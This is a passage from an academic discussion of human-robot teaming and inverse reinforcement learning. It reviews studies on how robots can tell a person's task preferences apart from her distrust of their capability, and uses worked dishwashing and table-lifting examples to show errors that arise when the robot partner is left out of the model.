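In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations how much, from 1 to 5, they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely. This question is close to the perfect-robot test. The average answer was above the midpoint for 46 percent of the 844 tasks, but for only 17 percent of the tasks in arts, design and media. Workers wanted automation less for tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and for tasks where they feared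 for their jobs (−0.22).

AI experts also rated how well current systems could do each task, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with what workers wanted. This could mean that role preferences matter more than capability. It could also be because workers act on their own beliefs about what AI can do, which may differ from the experts', and weren't told how well the system would do the task. Of the 28 percent of workers who voiced fears or other negative views about AI in their work, 45 percent doubted its accuracy, capability or reliability, so a perfect system would probably remove some of their reluctance.

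Shao and colleagues also report that, for 47.5 percent of tasks, workers preferred more human involvement than experts thought necessary. But the survey asked how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively, so a worker who would gladly give up the task could still answer "a lot" because she doubts the software.

In a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, and people who expected automation to make their lives less fulfilling wanted less. Both associations remained after controlling for the other factors, which suggests that distrust and role preferences are separate reasons for people to keep a task for themselves.

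An experiment can control what participants believe about capability by telling them. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, had people play managers who assigned projects to either an AI system or a human worker. The managers saw how accurate each would be and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with her alternative. In the first experiment, with 200 participants, about 3.5 points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy. A worker who was 10 points less accurate than the AI had an even chance of getting the project if she would enjoy it about 35 points more than her alternative.

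Another 600 participants also saw the stakes of each project. The exchange rate rose from 3.0 points of enjoyment at low stakes to 6.1 at high stakes. Some increase is expected, because higher stakes raise v and don't change k. But the weight on enjoyment also fell by a third from low to high stakes, so participants seem to have thought enjoyment should count for less when the result matters a lot. Participants were making choices about someone else's enjoyment on invented projects, and people may give their own enjoyment more or less weight.

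### Learning which jobs a person wants

Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, designed a robot that learns role preferences during the work. The reward is a sum of three parts:

R = R_task(s, aᴿ, aᴴ, s′) + R_robot(s, aᴿ, s′) + R_human(s, aᴴ, s′).

The task reward depends on what the pair achieves. The robot's individual reward is low for actions that suit it badly, such as picking up a smooth bowl with a two-finger gripper. The person's individual reward represents which jobs she would rather do herself, like k in the example of the glasses. She knows all three parts, and the robot has to infer her individual reward.

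The robot updates its beliefs about R_human after each action the human takes. It assumes that she is optimistic, choosing as if the robot will respond in the way that is best for the team given her true preferences. The update depends only on whether her action was the best one under a given hypothesis, not on how much better it was. With Zhao and colleagues' settings, an action that is best under one hypothesis but not under another multiplies the odds in favour of the first by e^0.8, or about 2.2. If these are the only two hypotheses, five such actions raise the probability of the first from 50 percent to 98 percent.

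They tested the robot in a simulated decluttering task with three kinds of object, two of them too heavy for one partner to lift alone. Clearing an object earned a reward of 2, and the person's individual rewards ranged from 1 to 10, so role preferences mattered a lot. The robot did well with partners who were optimistic in the way it assumed. It also did well with partners who treated all robot actions as equally likely, although none of the tested robots expected this. Fisac and colleagues' pragmatic robot did better with partners who were deliberately teaching.

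A robot can also arrange the work so that the person's choices reveal more. Suppose three bowls and a cup remain in the dishwasher. If the robot takes the cup, the person can only take a bowl, and the robot learns nothing about which she prefers. If it takes a bowl, she can choose between a bowl and the cup. Zhao and colleagues built a second version of the robot that looks for such situations. It lost some reward in the early rounds, and on average it did not do significantly better in the simulated decluttering.

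In a pilot study, five people worked with four robots for three rounds each. In the last round, teams earned 86 percent of the best possible reward with the version that looks for informative situations and 72 percent with the basic version. They earned 62 percent with a robot that learned a single combined reward and 48 percent with one that expected teaching. The researchers ran no statistical tests on such a small group, and a couple of confused participants could account for much of the difference.

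Zhao and colleagues introduce their work with an example in which a person unloads the glassware herself because she doesn't trust the robot with it. They treat this as her preferred contribution, so their model would include her distrust in R_human. If the robot gets a better gripper, R_robot changes but R_human stays the same, so the robot goes on leaving the glasses to her. For the wary woman, the model would infer a k of 2.5 and predict that she washes the glasses 88 percent of the time when working with a perfect robot, but the true figure is 38 percent.

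R_human also depends only on the human's own action, so it can represent "I want to wash the glasses" but not "I don't want the robot to touch them". The second is closer to what a distrustful person means. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward would have to include the robot's actions to represent such wishes.

### When people get the jobs they like

A robot may correctly learn someone's role preferences and follow them, yet still not please her. In *Coordination of Human-Robot Teaming with Human Task Preferences* (Gombolay, Huang and Shah, 2015), 17 people assembled a Lego model with a human assistant and a robot that could only fetch parts. The robot's scheduling program gave participants mostly the kind of task they preferred, gave them mostly the other kind, or ignored their preferences.

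Participants said they would most like to work again with a robot that followed their preferences, then with one that didn't know them, and least with one that did the opposite. These questions described how each robot behaved, so the answers are not very surprising. After the rounds, however, participants agreed more strongly that the robot *didn't* understand what they were trying to accomplish when it had followed their preferences than when it had gone against them.

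Most participants preferred building to fetching, but the assistant was usually better at building, so the schedules that followed their preferences gave them less to do. They worked for an average of 373 seconds under those schedules, compared with 448 when the robot went against their preferences. Gombolay and colleagues conclude that people's task preferences have to be balanced against their desire to be useful. The evidence for this is thin, because the result comes from one of 21 questions (p = 0.048). The researchers also kept the schedules about equally long, so they didn't measure how much longer the work would have taken if the robot had followed people's preferences. But Gombolay (2017) also concluded from a larger set of experiments that workload and preferences about the work interact.

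### Types of people

Other researchers learn what people want the robot to do. *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies a job in which a person refinishes the surface of a box while an industrial robot holds it. Fifteen people first demonstrated the task by choosing the robot's actions as well as their own.

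An algorithm sorted these demonstrations into types. It described each type by how likely each action was to follow any other, assigned every demonstration to the type that fit it best, recalculated the types, and repeated until the assignments stopped changing. It found four types, which differed in whether the box moved left or right and whether it was tilted and lowered. IRL then produced a reward function for each type. With a new partner, the robot only has to work out her type from her first movements, which takes much less data than learning her reward from scratch.

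The researchers analysed data from 30 new participants, who agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it inferred their type than when they had to command it. Average completion times did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The participants also found the robot that inferred their type more responsive than one whose types and rewards an expert had written by hand.

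A participant's type in this sense can change with where they stand. Participants worked from four different places, and the box position that suited them differed between them. The same person could belong to one type on the left and another on the right, while wanting a comfortable posture and a well-finished box in both places.

Several participants preferred to give commands. People who were faster at commanding the robot also tended to like doing so more (a correlation of −0.58 between time taken and preference). For some, this apparent role preference may have been less about being in control than about using the method that worked best for them.

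### Insisting on a worse plan

Following a person's preferred plan is a mistake if she chose it because she misjudged the robot's capabilities. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, consider a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The robot's sensor points forwards, so the task goes better if the robot faces the door. Someone who doesn't know about the sensor may want the robot to face the other way.

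In the *bounded-memory adaptation model*, each partner follows a mode, in this case one of the two directions for turning the table. If they try to turn it in different directions, it doesn't move. The person considers only the last few steps, then switches to the robot's mode with probability α, called her adaptability, and otherwise keeps to her own.

The robot doesn't know α. Suppose it starts by treating 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, so the average is 0.5. If she has seen the robot's direction and keeps to her own, the average falls to 0.25, and a second refusal lowers it to about 0.17. The robot pushes for the better plan until it is confident that she won't adapt, and then follows her plan.

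The assumed length of her memory matters. In a pilot study where the model assumed a memory of one step, 23 percent of participants got into a loop with the robot, like two pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. When these participants went back to their own plan, the robot wrongly inferred that they were adapting to it. In the main experiments, the model assumed a memory of three steps.

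Sixty-nine people did the task online, watching videos of the robot. All of them had at first chosen the worse plan, which looked quicker because the table started at a slight angle. With the robot that used this model, 57 percent ended up with the better plan, compared with 26 percent for a robot that learned their preference by switching roles with them. A third robot never gave way, so everyone working with it had to adapt, and participants rated it as less trustworthy than the robot that used the model.

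The people who changed plans hadn't necessarily learned why the other plan was better. Some guessed that the robot wanted to face the door, but others thought it probably couldn't move backwards, mistaking its policy for a limit on its capability.

### Comply, or show her what it can do?

One reason for the robot to comply is that it knows little about her reasons. A plan is better only according to some reward, and the reward researchers supplied in the table-carrying study left out what participants preferred. In another version of the study, a person and a robot met in a hallway, and the robot's supposedly better side always conflicted with the participant's choice. Of the people who had given way over the table but not in the hallway, 29 percent said they were on the correct side because one should walk on the right, a convention the robot's reward didn't include. Pushing also has a drawback,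 as the ratings of the stubborn robot show.

However, a robot that complies can make a person's mistake permanent. Nikolaidis and colleagues had 43 people carry the table four times, with the robot trying afresh to guide them halfway through. Those who had got their own way at first came to trust the robot more, but only 13 percent of them then switched to the better plan. Their own plan had worked, so they had no reason to doubt it. In the hallway task, 79 percent of the people who hadn't adapted to the robot when carrying the table again refused to adapt, and some explained that they knew it would give way. Insisting was a sensible response to a robot that always yielded, so α measured their expectations of the robot as much as any stubbornness.

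Instead of giving way or pushing, the robot can wash a jam jar while the woman watches, then leave the glasses to her if she still wants to wash them. This shows her how well it washes glass, which she wouldn't learn from struggling with it over a table. Her response helps the robot work out whether she was washing the glasses because she doubted its ability or because she prefers to do it herself.

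Whether a demonstration is worthwhile depends on how long the woman and the robot will work together. Suppose the robot is perfect and thinks she is equally likely to be the wary woman or the one who enjoys the job. Handing over the glasses is worth 0.5 an evening to the wary woman and nothing to the other, who will keep the job. Suppose also that the time and annoyance of a demonstration amount to a loss of 3. Over 20 evenings the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 5, so the demonstration is worthwhile, but over 10 evenings the gain is only 2.5, so it is not. If she keeps the job out of habit or a mistaken belief, a demonstration seems clearly better than silent compliance. If she has already seen what the robot can do and still wants the job, the robot should stop offering.

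### Does the distinction make any difference?

As long as nothing changes, distinguishing between these explanations makes no practical difference. The woman will wash the glasses whether she is wary or enjoys the job, and in either case the robot's best policy is to leave the job to her.

The two kinds of preference lead to different behaviour when the robot changes. Suppose it gets a perfect gripper and both women know this. An observer is initially 50 percent sure that the woman he is watching is the one who enjoys washing the glasses. If she washes them on each of the next three evenings, he should become 93 percent sure. Before the change, even three hundred such evenings would have left him at 50 percent, because both women would have behaved the same way.

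The robot could wait for the new gripper and find out then, as the sceptic might answer, but only if it offers to wash the glasses. A robot that has recorded "prefers to wash the glasses" as a fixed fact about her will never offer, so she will go on washing them. Someone also has to tell her about the gripper. Otherwise b stays at 0.7, and the wary woman washes the glasses as often as before, even though the robot would never break one.

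## Errors from inferring preferences without modelling the partner

Ordinary IRL models a woman who shares the dishwashing with a robot as if she were alone. It leaves out the possibility that she washes the glasses herself because she distrusts the robot, rather than because she enjoys it. This can lead to large errors about her preferences, even if she is perfectly rational and the observer has watched her for years.

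### The missing premise

Suppose she carries the plates to the kitchen while the robot carries the glasses. An observer might reason like this:

1. She took the plates when she could have taken the glasses.
2. People choose the actions that best serve their preferences.
3. Therefore, she cares more about the plates than about the glasses.

The conclusion would follow if taking the plates meant leaving the glasses on the table, but the robot carries whatever she leaves, so her choice shows only that she preferred this way of dividing the work to the other. If the robot is very reliable, she may have left it the glasses because they matter more to her.

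To infer a person's preference from her action, the observer must also assume something about what she expected the robot to do after each action she could have taken. Leaving the robot out of the model doesn't avoid this, because it amounts to assuming that she expected the robot to do nothing. That assumption is reasonable if the robot is charging in the next room, but not if it is standing at the table with a tray.

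### Misreading a shared load

In the lifting task, the woman who minds the shortfall as much as her own effort (q = 1) lifts 2 of the 10 units when the robot lifts 6.

The person's best effort always equals q times the shortfall, where q is how much she cares about the result, so an observer can estimate q by dividing her effort by the shortfall. Her effort is 2 and 2 units stay unlifted, which gives 2/2 = 1. If the observer ignores the robot, he thinks she is leaving 8 units unlifted, gets 2/8 = 0.25, and concludes that she cares about the result a quarter as much as she actually does.

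The table repeats this calculation for other robots and for a woman with q = 4.

| Robot lifts | Woman with q = 1 lifts | Her inferred q | Woman with q = 4 lifts | Her inferred q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 6.4 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The more the robot helps, the less each woman seems to care. The error also changes how the women compare. The woman with q = 4, working beside the robot that lifts 6, seems to care less than half as much as the woman with q = 1 working alone. Watching them for longer would only make the observer more certain of the wrong estimates.

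Suppose he then sets up a robot to lift the table without the first woman, with effort penalised as before. Using his estimate of 0.25, the robot lifts 2 units and leaves 8. With the correct value, it would lift 5 and leave 5. By her formula, the penalty is 8² + 2² = 68 instead of 5² + 5² = 50.

### When the error matters

The wrong estimate does no harm while the same robot keeps lifting 6 units of the same load, because the observer correctly predicts that she will lift 2.

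His predictions fail when the robot or the load changes. If a replacement robot lifts only 2 units, she will lift 4, but he still expects 2. If an upgraded robot lifts 8, she will lift only 1, and he may think she has lost interest. If the original robot stays but the load grows to 14, she will lift 4, but he expects 2.8, which is what a person working alone with q = 0.25 would lift.

The observer is often the robot, which can use its estimate to decide how much to lift. Suppose the robot's effort counts as much as the person's, and it overlooks its own contribution when it interprets what she does. After seeing her lift 2, it concludes that she hardly minds the shortfall and cuts its own effort from 6 to 1.6. She responds by lifting 4.2, so the robot raises its estimate of q to 0.72 and helps a little more. They settle with her lifting about 3.8 and the robot about 2.4, with the robot estimating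 q at 0.62. If the robot had the right value of q, they would each lift 3⅓.

The total penalty is then only about 4 percent higher than necessary. The error partly corrects itself because she works harder when the robot does less, which makes her seem to care more. A robot that lifts the table alone gets no such correction, and its penalty of 68 is 36 percent higher than necessary.

### The wrong robot is a wrong transition function

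The transition function of the woman's induced environment includes the robot's behaviour, so an observer who assumes the wrong robot also assumes the wrong transition function. Results about errors in ordinary IRL therefore apply here too, although they come from work on people acting alone.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which false assumptions an observer can make and still infer a reward with the right optimal policies. They assumed finitely many states and actions and, in effect, unlimited data. An observer who uses the noisily rational model with the wrong β still recovers a reward that ranks all policies correctly, but one who uses the wrong transition function is not guaranteed to find even the right optimal policies. They presumed that if the assumed transition function was nearly right, the inferred reward's optimal policies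 would be nearly right too.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are mostly unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed transition function is wrong at all, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

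This is because an observer can infer from behaviour only the average value of an action over its possible outcomes. For example, two women might each work with the robot that succeeds with the wine glass nine times in ten. The first gains 3 if it succeeds and loses 9 if it breaks the glass. The second hates these glasses, so she gains 1 if the robot clears one safely and 9 if it breaks one. Leaving the glass to the robot is worth 1.8 to the first woman, as before, and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 to the second, so they behave identically.

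Now suppose the observer thinks the robot succeeds only 70% of the time. Since the women behave identically, he must draw the same conclusion about both. But if the robot did succeed at that rate, leaving the glass would be worth −0.6 to the first woman and 3.4 to the second, so he is badly wrong about at least one of them.

Skalse and Abate's example is a slippery grid, where someone who tries to step right is equally likely to move right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Two different rewards can both make stepping right worth 1 on average. One gives 1 for any move to the right, while the other gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. If the grid isn't slippery and people move exactly where they intend to, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

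Even an observer who knows that the robot succeeds nine times in ten can't tell the two women apart, but his estimate will at least predict what they do with this robot. In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies after the transition function changes, even if the observer's original assumptions were correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise finds that the noisily rational model leaves little ambiguity about the reward as long as one evaluates it in the environment where it was learned.

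### How much a small error matters

A guarantee that covers every possible reward also has to cover very strange ones. Suppose the observer thinks the robot succeeds 89 percent of the time when it really succeeds 90 percent of the time. A woman could value leaving the glass for the robot at 1.8 with the real success rate and −1.8 with the assumed one, but only if a safely cleared glass were worth 37.8 to her and a broken one −322.2. If the two success rates were closer, her reward would have to be even more extreme to produce the same difference.

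If the observer already knows that a cleared glass is worth 3 to her, he only has to infer the value of a broken one, which is actually −9. Her behaviour implies that leaving the glass to the robot is worth 1.8. From this he would infer −7.9 for a broken glass if he thought the robot succeeded 89 percent of the time, −1 if he thought it succeeded 70 percent of the time, and +0.6 at 50 percent. A small error about the robot therefore leads to a small error about her preferences, but a large enough error can make a broken glass seem to have positive value to her. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the restricted set must still include the true reward.

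Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although their first result is negative. For any set of recorded actions in a task with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose true θ is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. They consider this unlikely in practice because the construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to record.

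Their positive result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as θ changes, both for the person and for the observer's model. Roughly, once an increase in θ has made an action less attractive, a further increase cannot make it more attractive again. They also assume that the data single out one best θ. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between her policy and the assumed one,

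where c measures how strong the curvature is. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

They then bound this divergence by the error in the transition function, multiplied by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)².

With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is 1,000. Mistaking a 90 percent success rate for 89 percent shifts the outcome probabilities by 0.02 in total, so the bound on the divergence is 20. The divergence between always taking the same action and choosing among all five at random is only 1.6. The bound shows that the error shrinks to zero as the observer's model of the robot improves, but it gives very little information about how large the error is for any particular robot.

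Their experiments are more informative. In three small grids, simulated people underestimated how often they would move in an unintended direction, and the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence. Ten real people also played Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. An observer who took them for expert pilots might think they were aiming for a closer pad. As Hong and colleagues made their model more like the real players, its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily.

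Skalse and Abate object that θ can be nearly right while the inferred reward ranks policies in the opposite order, and that real data rarely single out one reward. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. The disagreement is partly about which rewards an observer has to consider. Hong and colleagues' result seems the better guide when the observer already knows what matters in the task and has only one or two numbers to estimate, as with the broken glass. Skalse and Abate's warning matters more if the observer has to learn from scratch what matters. But leaving the robot out of the model when it lifts 6 of the 10 units is a large error, and neither result suggests that doing so is safe.

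A person who adapts to a partner isn't necessarily harder to understand than one who works alone. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared an observer who knew each person's bias with one who assumed everyone was noisily rational. The false assumption impaired the inference far more than the biases did. In one case, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because she couldn't see a better one farther away, and the observer who thought she could see both misjudged what she wanted. Similarly, when the woman lifts 2 units, the observer can infer q exactly if he knows what the robot is lifting.

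### Options she never had

A partner can also change which options a person has. In the maze, the robot decides which doors are open, and an observer who thinks they are all open will misinterpret the person's route. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates this kind of mistake with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she compared both packets will conclude that she likes flashy packaging.

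One study tested robots that were wrong, in different ways, about which paths a person could choose from. It used four simulated grids in which reaching the goal was worth 2. A simulated person chose the best path from her own list of options, and a robot inferred her reward using a different list. The study measured how much reward this robot lost compared with one that knew her real list.

In one version, the robot's list contained all her real options and a better path that she couldn't take, and the robot lost an average of 0.23. When the list also left out some of her real options, the average loss was 2.06. The most common result was no loss, and a single loss of 24.7 accounts for about half of the higher average, so its exact value isn't very reliable.

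The worst losses are easier to explain. Suppose the open doors leave the woman a choice between an 8-minute route and a 10-minute one, and she takes the shorter. If the observer thinks her options were routes of 3, 5 and 8 minutes, he will think she chose the longest and conclude that she likes long walks, when she actually prefers short ones.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that mistakes about which options a person has can be harmless on average. This requires that the person would choose the same thing from the real list of options as from the one the observer mistakes it for, and that the observer is equally likely to mistake either list for the other. An observer who ignores the robot doesn't meet the second condition, because he always mistakes a person with a partner for a person without one and never the reverse, so his errors don't cancel out.

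### Copied policies

A robot can copy what people do instead of inferring their preferences. In *behavioural cloning*, a program learns from recordings to predict which action a person takes in each state, then takes that action itself. The recordings show how the person responded to their partner at the time, so the copied behaviour depends on that partner even though the program has no model of the partner.

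Suppose a program copies the woman who reaches for the bottle because her robot usually goes for the plate. If the program is paired with a robot that usually goes for the bottle, it will still reach for the bottle and get in the way, whereas the woman would switch to the plate once she learned the new robot's habits. Two copies of the person in the lifting task would also do badly together, because each would lift 2 units and leave the other 6 to a robot that isn't there.

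A policy that copies people's recorded behaviour may respond to a partner's movements if the recordings show how people responded to them. But it can only learn responses to the kinds of partner in the recordings, and may act unhelpfully when a new partner creates a situation that the recordings don't include.

Researchers have studied this problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a cramped kitchen and try to serve as many onion soups as possible. As Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) summarize in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, Carroll and colleagues (2019) recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens. Agents that learned to play using models of these people did better than agents that had trained only with themselves. An agent that trains with itself learns to rely on its own habits, which a new partner may not share.

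In one method, Carroll and colleagues trained an agent to work well with a model that imitates recorded human players. This prepares the agent for a typical human player, but the recordings show people playing with other people. During training, the model therefore responds to the agent as people responded to each other, and real people may respond differently to a new kind of partner.

Zhao and colleagues wanted an agent that could handle more than one typical player. They grouped the recorded pairs by how each pair ordered and divided the work, then trained a separate policy for each group. With a new partner, the agent gives more weight to the policies that best predict that partner's recent actions, and chooses its own action by a weighted vote among them.

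A study with 125 participants compared the new agent with an older one trained on a single copy of the human players. Each participant played a 60-second round with each agent in all five kitchens. Teams with the new agent served significantly more soups in two kitchens, and the scores did not differ significantly in the other three. Participants preferred the new agent in one kitchen and the older one in another.

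Before the study, Zhao and colleagues tested both agents with a copy of the recorded players. The new agent generally did better, but in the Forced Coordination kitchen it did worse in one of the two positions. With real people, this was one of the two kitchens where the new agent earned significantly higher scores, and the only one where participants preferred it. The copy was therefore a poor guide to which kitchens would show a benefit. People may have behaved differently with the agents than the recorded players had with each other, but a single copy of many different players could also be inaccurate for other reasons.

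The training method itself produces the kind of misreading seen in the lifting task. Zhao and colleagues used IRL to find a reward for each group of pairs, based on events such as picking up a dish, putting an onion in an empty pot and serving a soup. The game gave every pair the same aim, to serve soups, but the method could assign groups different rewards because they organized the work differently. This does no harm if the rewards are used only to train agents for the same kitchens, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that one group liked picking up dishes more than another.

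Matching a partner's way of working, even closely, isn't always the best response to it. In simulations, Zhao and colleagues found cases where two agents using the same strategy did worse than two using different ones.

### Whether predicting behaviour is enough

If a robot can predict what its partner will do, it may not need to know why. When its partner is about to pick up the plate, the robot should take the bottle, whether she loves the plate or just stands closest to it. *The Role of Adaptation in Collective Human–AI Teaming* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2022) lists a learned model of a partner's behaviour among the things a robot can adapt to, alongside goals, attitudes to risk and fatigue. Some of the robots it reviews need no estimate of the partner's preferences. They keep a policy for each type of past teammate and use the one for the type that most resembles the new partner.

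This defence works well in Overcooked because both players are told how many points a soup is worth, so the robot only has to work out who will do what. It also works when the team stays the same, because the wrong estimate of q did no harm as long as the robot kept lifting 6.

A program can also predict how a person will behave with a new partner if its recordings include enough different partners. Given recordings of the woman lifting 5 units alone, 4 beside a robot that lifts 2, and 2 beside a robot that lifts 6, a program could correctly predict that she would lift 3 beside one that lifts 4, without using the formula or her value of q. A single recording with one robot would not be enough.

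However, the robot also has to decide whether to lift 4. Even if it knows that she will then lift 3, leaving 3 units unlifted, it can't tell from that whether the result is worth the effort. In an assistance game, only the person knows how much the shortfall matters, so the robot needs some estimate of q as well as a prediction of her behaviour. If it has to work without her, it has none of her behaviour to predict, but it still has to do the job as she would want.

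Hong and colleagues give a similar reason for inferring rewards instead of copying policies: designers often don't know in advance where they will use the result. A reward can guide a robot in an environment where nobody has shown it what to do, but this helps only if the reward is right. In the lifting task, a robot that copies the woman and then works alone lifts 2 units. A robot that infers her preference while ignoring her partner gets q = 0.25, calculates the best effort for that value, and also lifts 2.

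## How to tell preference from capability in observed behaviour

The observer who ignored the robot in the lifting task estimated q at 0.25, although the woman minds the shortfall as much as her own effort. Telling him about the robot isn't enough, because he also needs to know how much help she expected from it.

### One effort and two unknowns

If she expects the robot to lift r of the 10 units, her effort is q times the shortfall she expects. An effort of 2 therefore gives

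q = 2 / (8 − r).

Every pair of values that satisfies this equation fits her behaviour equally well. She may expect no help and care little about the result (q = 0.25), expect 6 units of help and care moderately (q = 1), or expect 7.5 units and care a great deal (q = 4). Even if she lifts 2 on a hundred evenings, all of these remain possible. A quantity is *identifiable* if the observations and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Neither q nor r is identifiable here.

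Watching her lift the table alone reveals her preference, because she expects no help. She lifts 5 and leaves 5, so q is 1. If she then lifts 2 beside a robot, she expects a shortfall of 2 and is counting on the robot for 6. If she lifts 4 instead, she expects a shortfall of 4 and is counting on the robot for only 2. If the robot can actually give 6, she is lifting twice as much as she would if she knew that.

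This reasoning assumes that q is the same in both settings, but a role preference can make it differ. Suppose that effort bothers her less in company, so that q rises to 4 beside the robot. An effort of 4 then means that she expects 5 units of help rather than 2. The observer can test this with a heavier load. If the load is 14 and her expectation of help hasn't changed, she will lift 6 with a q of 1 and 2 units of expected help, or 7.2 with a q of 4 and 5 units.

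More observations help only if they add equations faster than they add unknowns. A second robot adds an equation for the person's effort but also an unknown, because she may expect something different from it. After watching her with ten robots, the observer has ten equations and eleven unknowns. The solo session adds an equation and no unknown. Watching her lift a heavier load beside a familiar robot also adds only an equation, and in this task it can replace the solo session. If she lifts 2 of 10 units and 4 of 14 beside the same robot, only q = 1 and r = 6 fit both efforts.

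### What each robot policy rules out

In interactive IRL, which Kleine Büning and colleagues developed with their maze, the person knows the robot's policy before she acts. The observer therefore doesn't have to guess what she expects, and he can learn something about her preference from how she acts under each new robot policy.

In the example of the glasses and plates, the woman succeeds nine times in ten at either job. She values the glasses 2.5 times as much as the plates, and the observer wants to infer this ratio. When she works with a robot that is worse than she is at both jobs, she should take the glasses if the ratio is greater than her advantage over the robot at the plates divided by her advantage at the glasses.

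| Robot's success with glasses | Robot's success with plates | She takes | Ratios that fit this choice | Ratios that fit every choice so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | glasses | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | plates | at most 4 | 1 to 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | glasses | at least 2 | 2 to 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | plates | at most 3 | 2 to 3 |

Another evening with any of these robots would add nothing, because she would make the same choice. A new robot is useful only if her choice would depend on which of the remaining ratios is correct. A robot that succeeds 60 percent of the time with the glasses and 50 percent with the plates would not help, because she would take the glasses at every ratio between 2 and 3.

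Kleine Büning and colleagues call a reward *feasible* if the person's observed policy would be a best response under it. In a task with many states, they test this with an inequality adapted from Ng and Russell's original work on IRL. If the reward depends only on the state, R is feasible when

(P_πᴿ,πᴴ − P_πᴿ,b)(I − γP_πᴿ,πᴴ)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

for every action b that she could have taken. P_πᴿ,πᴴ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the two policies, P_πᴿ,b is the same table if she takes action b, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the inverse matrix by R gives the long-run value of every state. The first bracket then compares where her own action leads with where b would have led. A reward passes the test if no other action would have led her, on average, to better states.

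Each robot policy πᴿ changes the probabilities and produces a new batch of inequalities. A reward must satisfy every batch, so the set of feasible rewards can shrink but never grow. Some harmless ambiguity always remains, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to every state's reward changes neither the human's choices nor the best joint plan.

### When one policy is enough

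Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that a single robot policy can sometimes remove all the other ambiguity. If the person responds optimally and the robot can create any transition probabilities for her, then there is a robot policy with an optimal response that only the true reward can explain, up to positive scaling and shift.

The proof relies on choices between options that the person values equally. In a simplified version, suppose having the glasses cleared is worth 10 to her, having the plates cleared is worth 4, and nothing is worth 0. She is then indifferent between having the plates cleared for certain and a 40 percent chance of having the glasses cleared. The robot sets up one situation in which the left button gives the plates and the right button gives the gamble, then swaps the buttons in a second situation. If she presses the left button both times, she has chosen each option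 once, and only a reward that values them equally fits both choices. A third situation, where the left button gives the better of two results, rules out the reward with all the values reversed.

The robot must already know that the right chance is 40 percent to build these situations, so the theorem is more useful for checking a guess than for making one. Kleine Büning and colleagues describe such a check, in which the robot plays the policy that would single out the reward it guessed and sees whether her response does so. She also has to break ties in the right way. If she took the plates both times, which is just as good for her, the observer would learn only that the plates are worth at least as much to her as the gamble.

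The condition on the robot is even harder to meet. A household robot can work more slowly or leave a job undone, but it can't give the person a 40 percent chance of clearing the glasses whenever she reaches for a plate. Kleine Büning and colleagues call this assumption very strong and note that good cooperation doesn't usually require it. A robot that knows only that the ratio is between 2 and 3 can already divide the work correctly in many situations.

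After each episode, the algorithm picks a reward that fits all the behaviour observed so far, plays the best policy for that reward, and watches how the person responds. Its average loss provably shrinks to zero if she responds optimally, she breaks ties at random, and at least one of her optimal responses would rule out any reward that leads to a bad joint plan.

### More variety or more of the same

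Observing behaviour in varied environments matters because a path gives little information about places that closed doors make unreachable. Kleine Büning and colleagues applied a standard Bayesian form of IRL separately to the path through each of the three mazes with a target in the top right corner. They inferred a different reward each time, although the target had not moved.

They then compared their interactive robot with one that learned only from responses to its first, randomly chosen policy. They ran simulations in the larger maze, which has 392 states when each state includes which rewards are left, and in randomly generated environments with 200 states. When the simulated person responded optimally and the robot saw her complete policy, the interactive robot was losing much less reward than the other within a few episodes.

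In a harder test, the person was noisily rational with β = 10. The robot did not know this and saw only the path she took in each episode. More paths in the same environment improved its estimate, but paths in new environments improved it much more.

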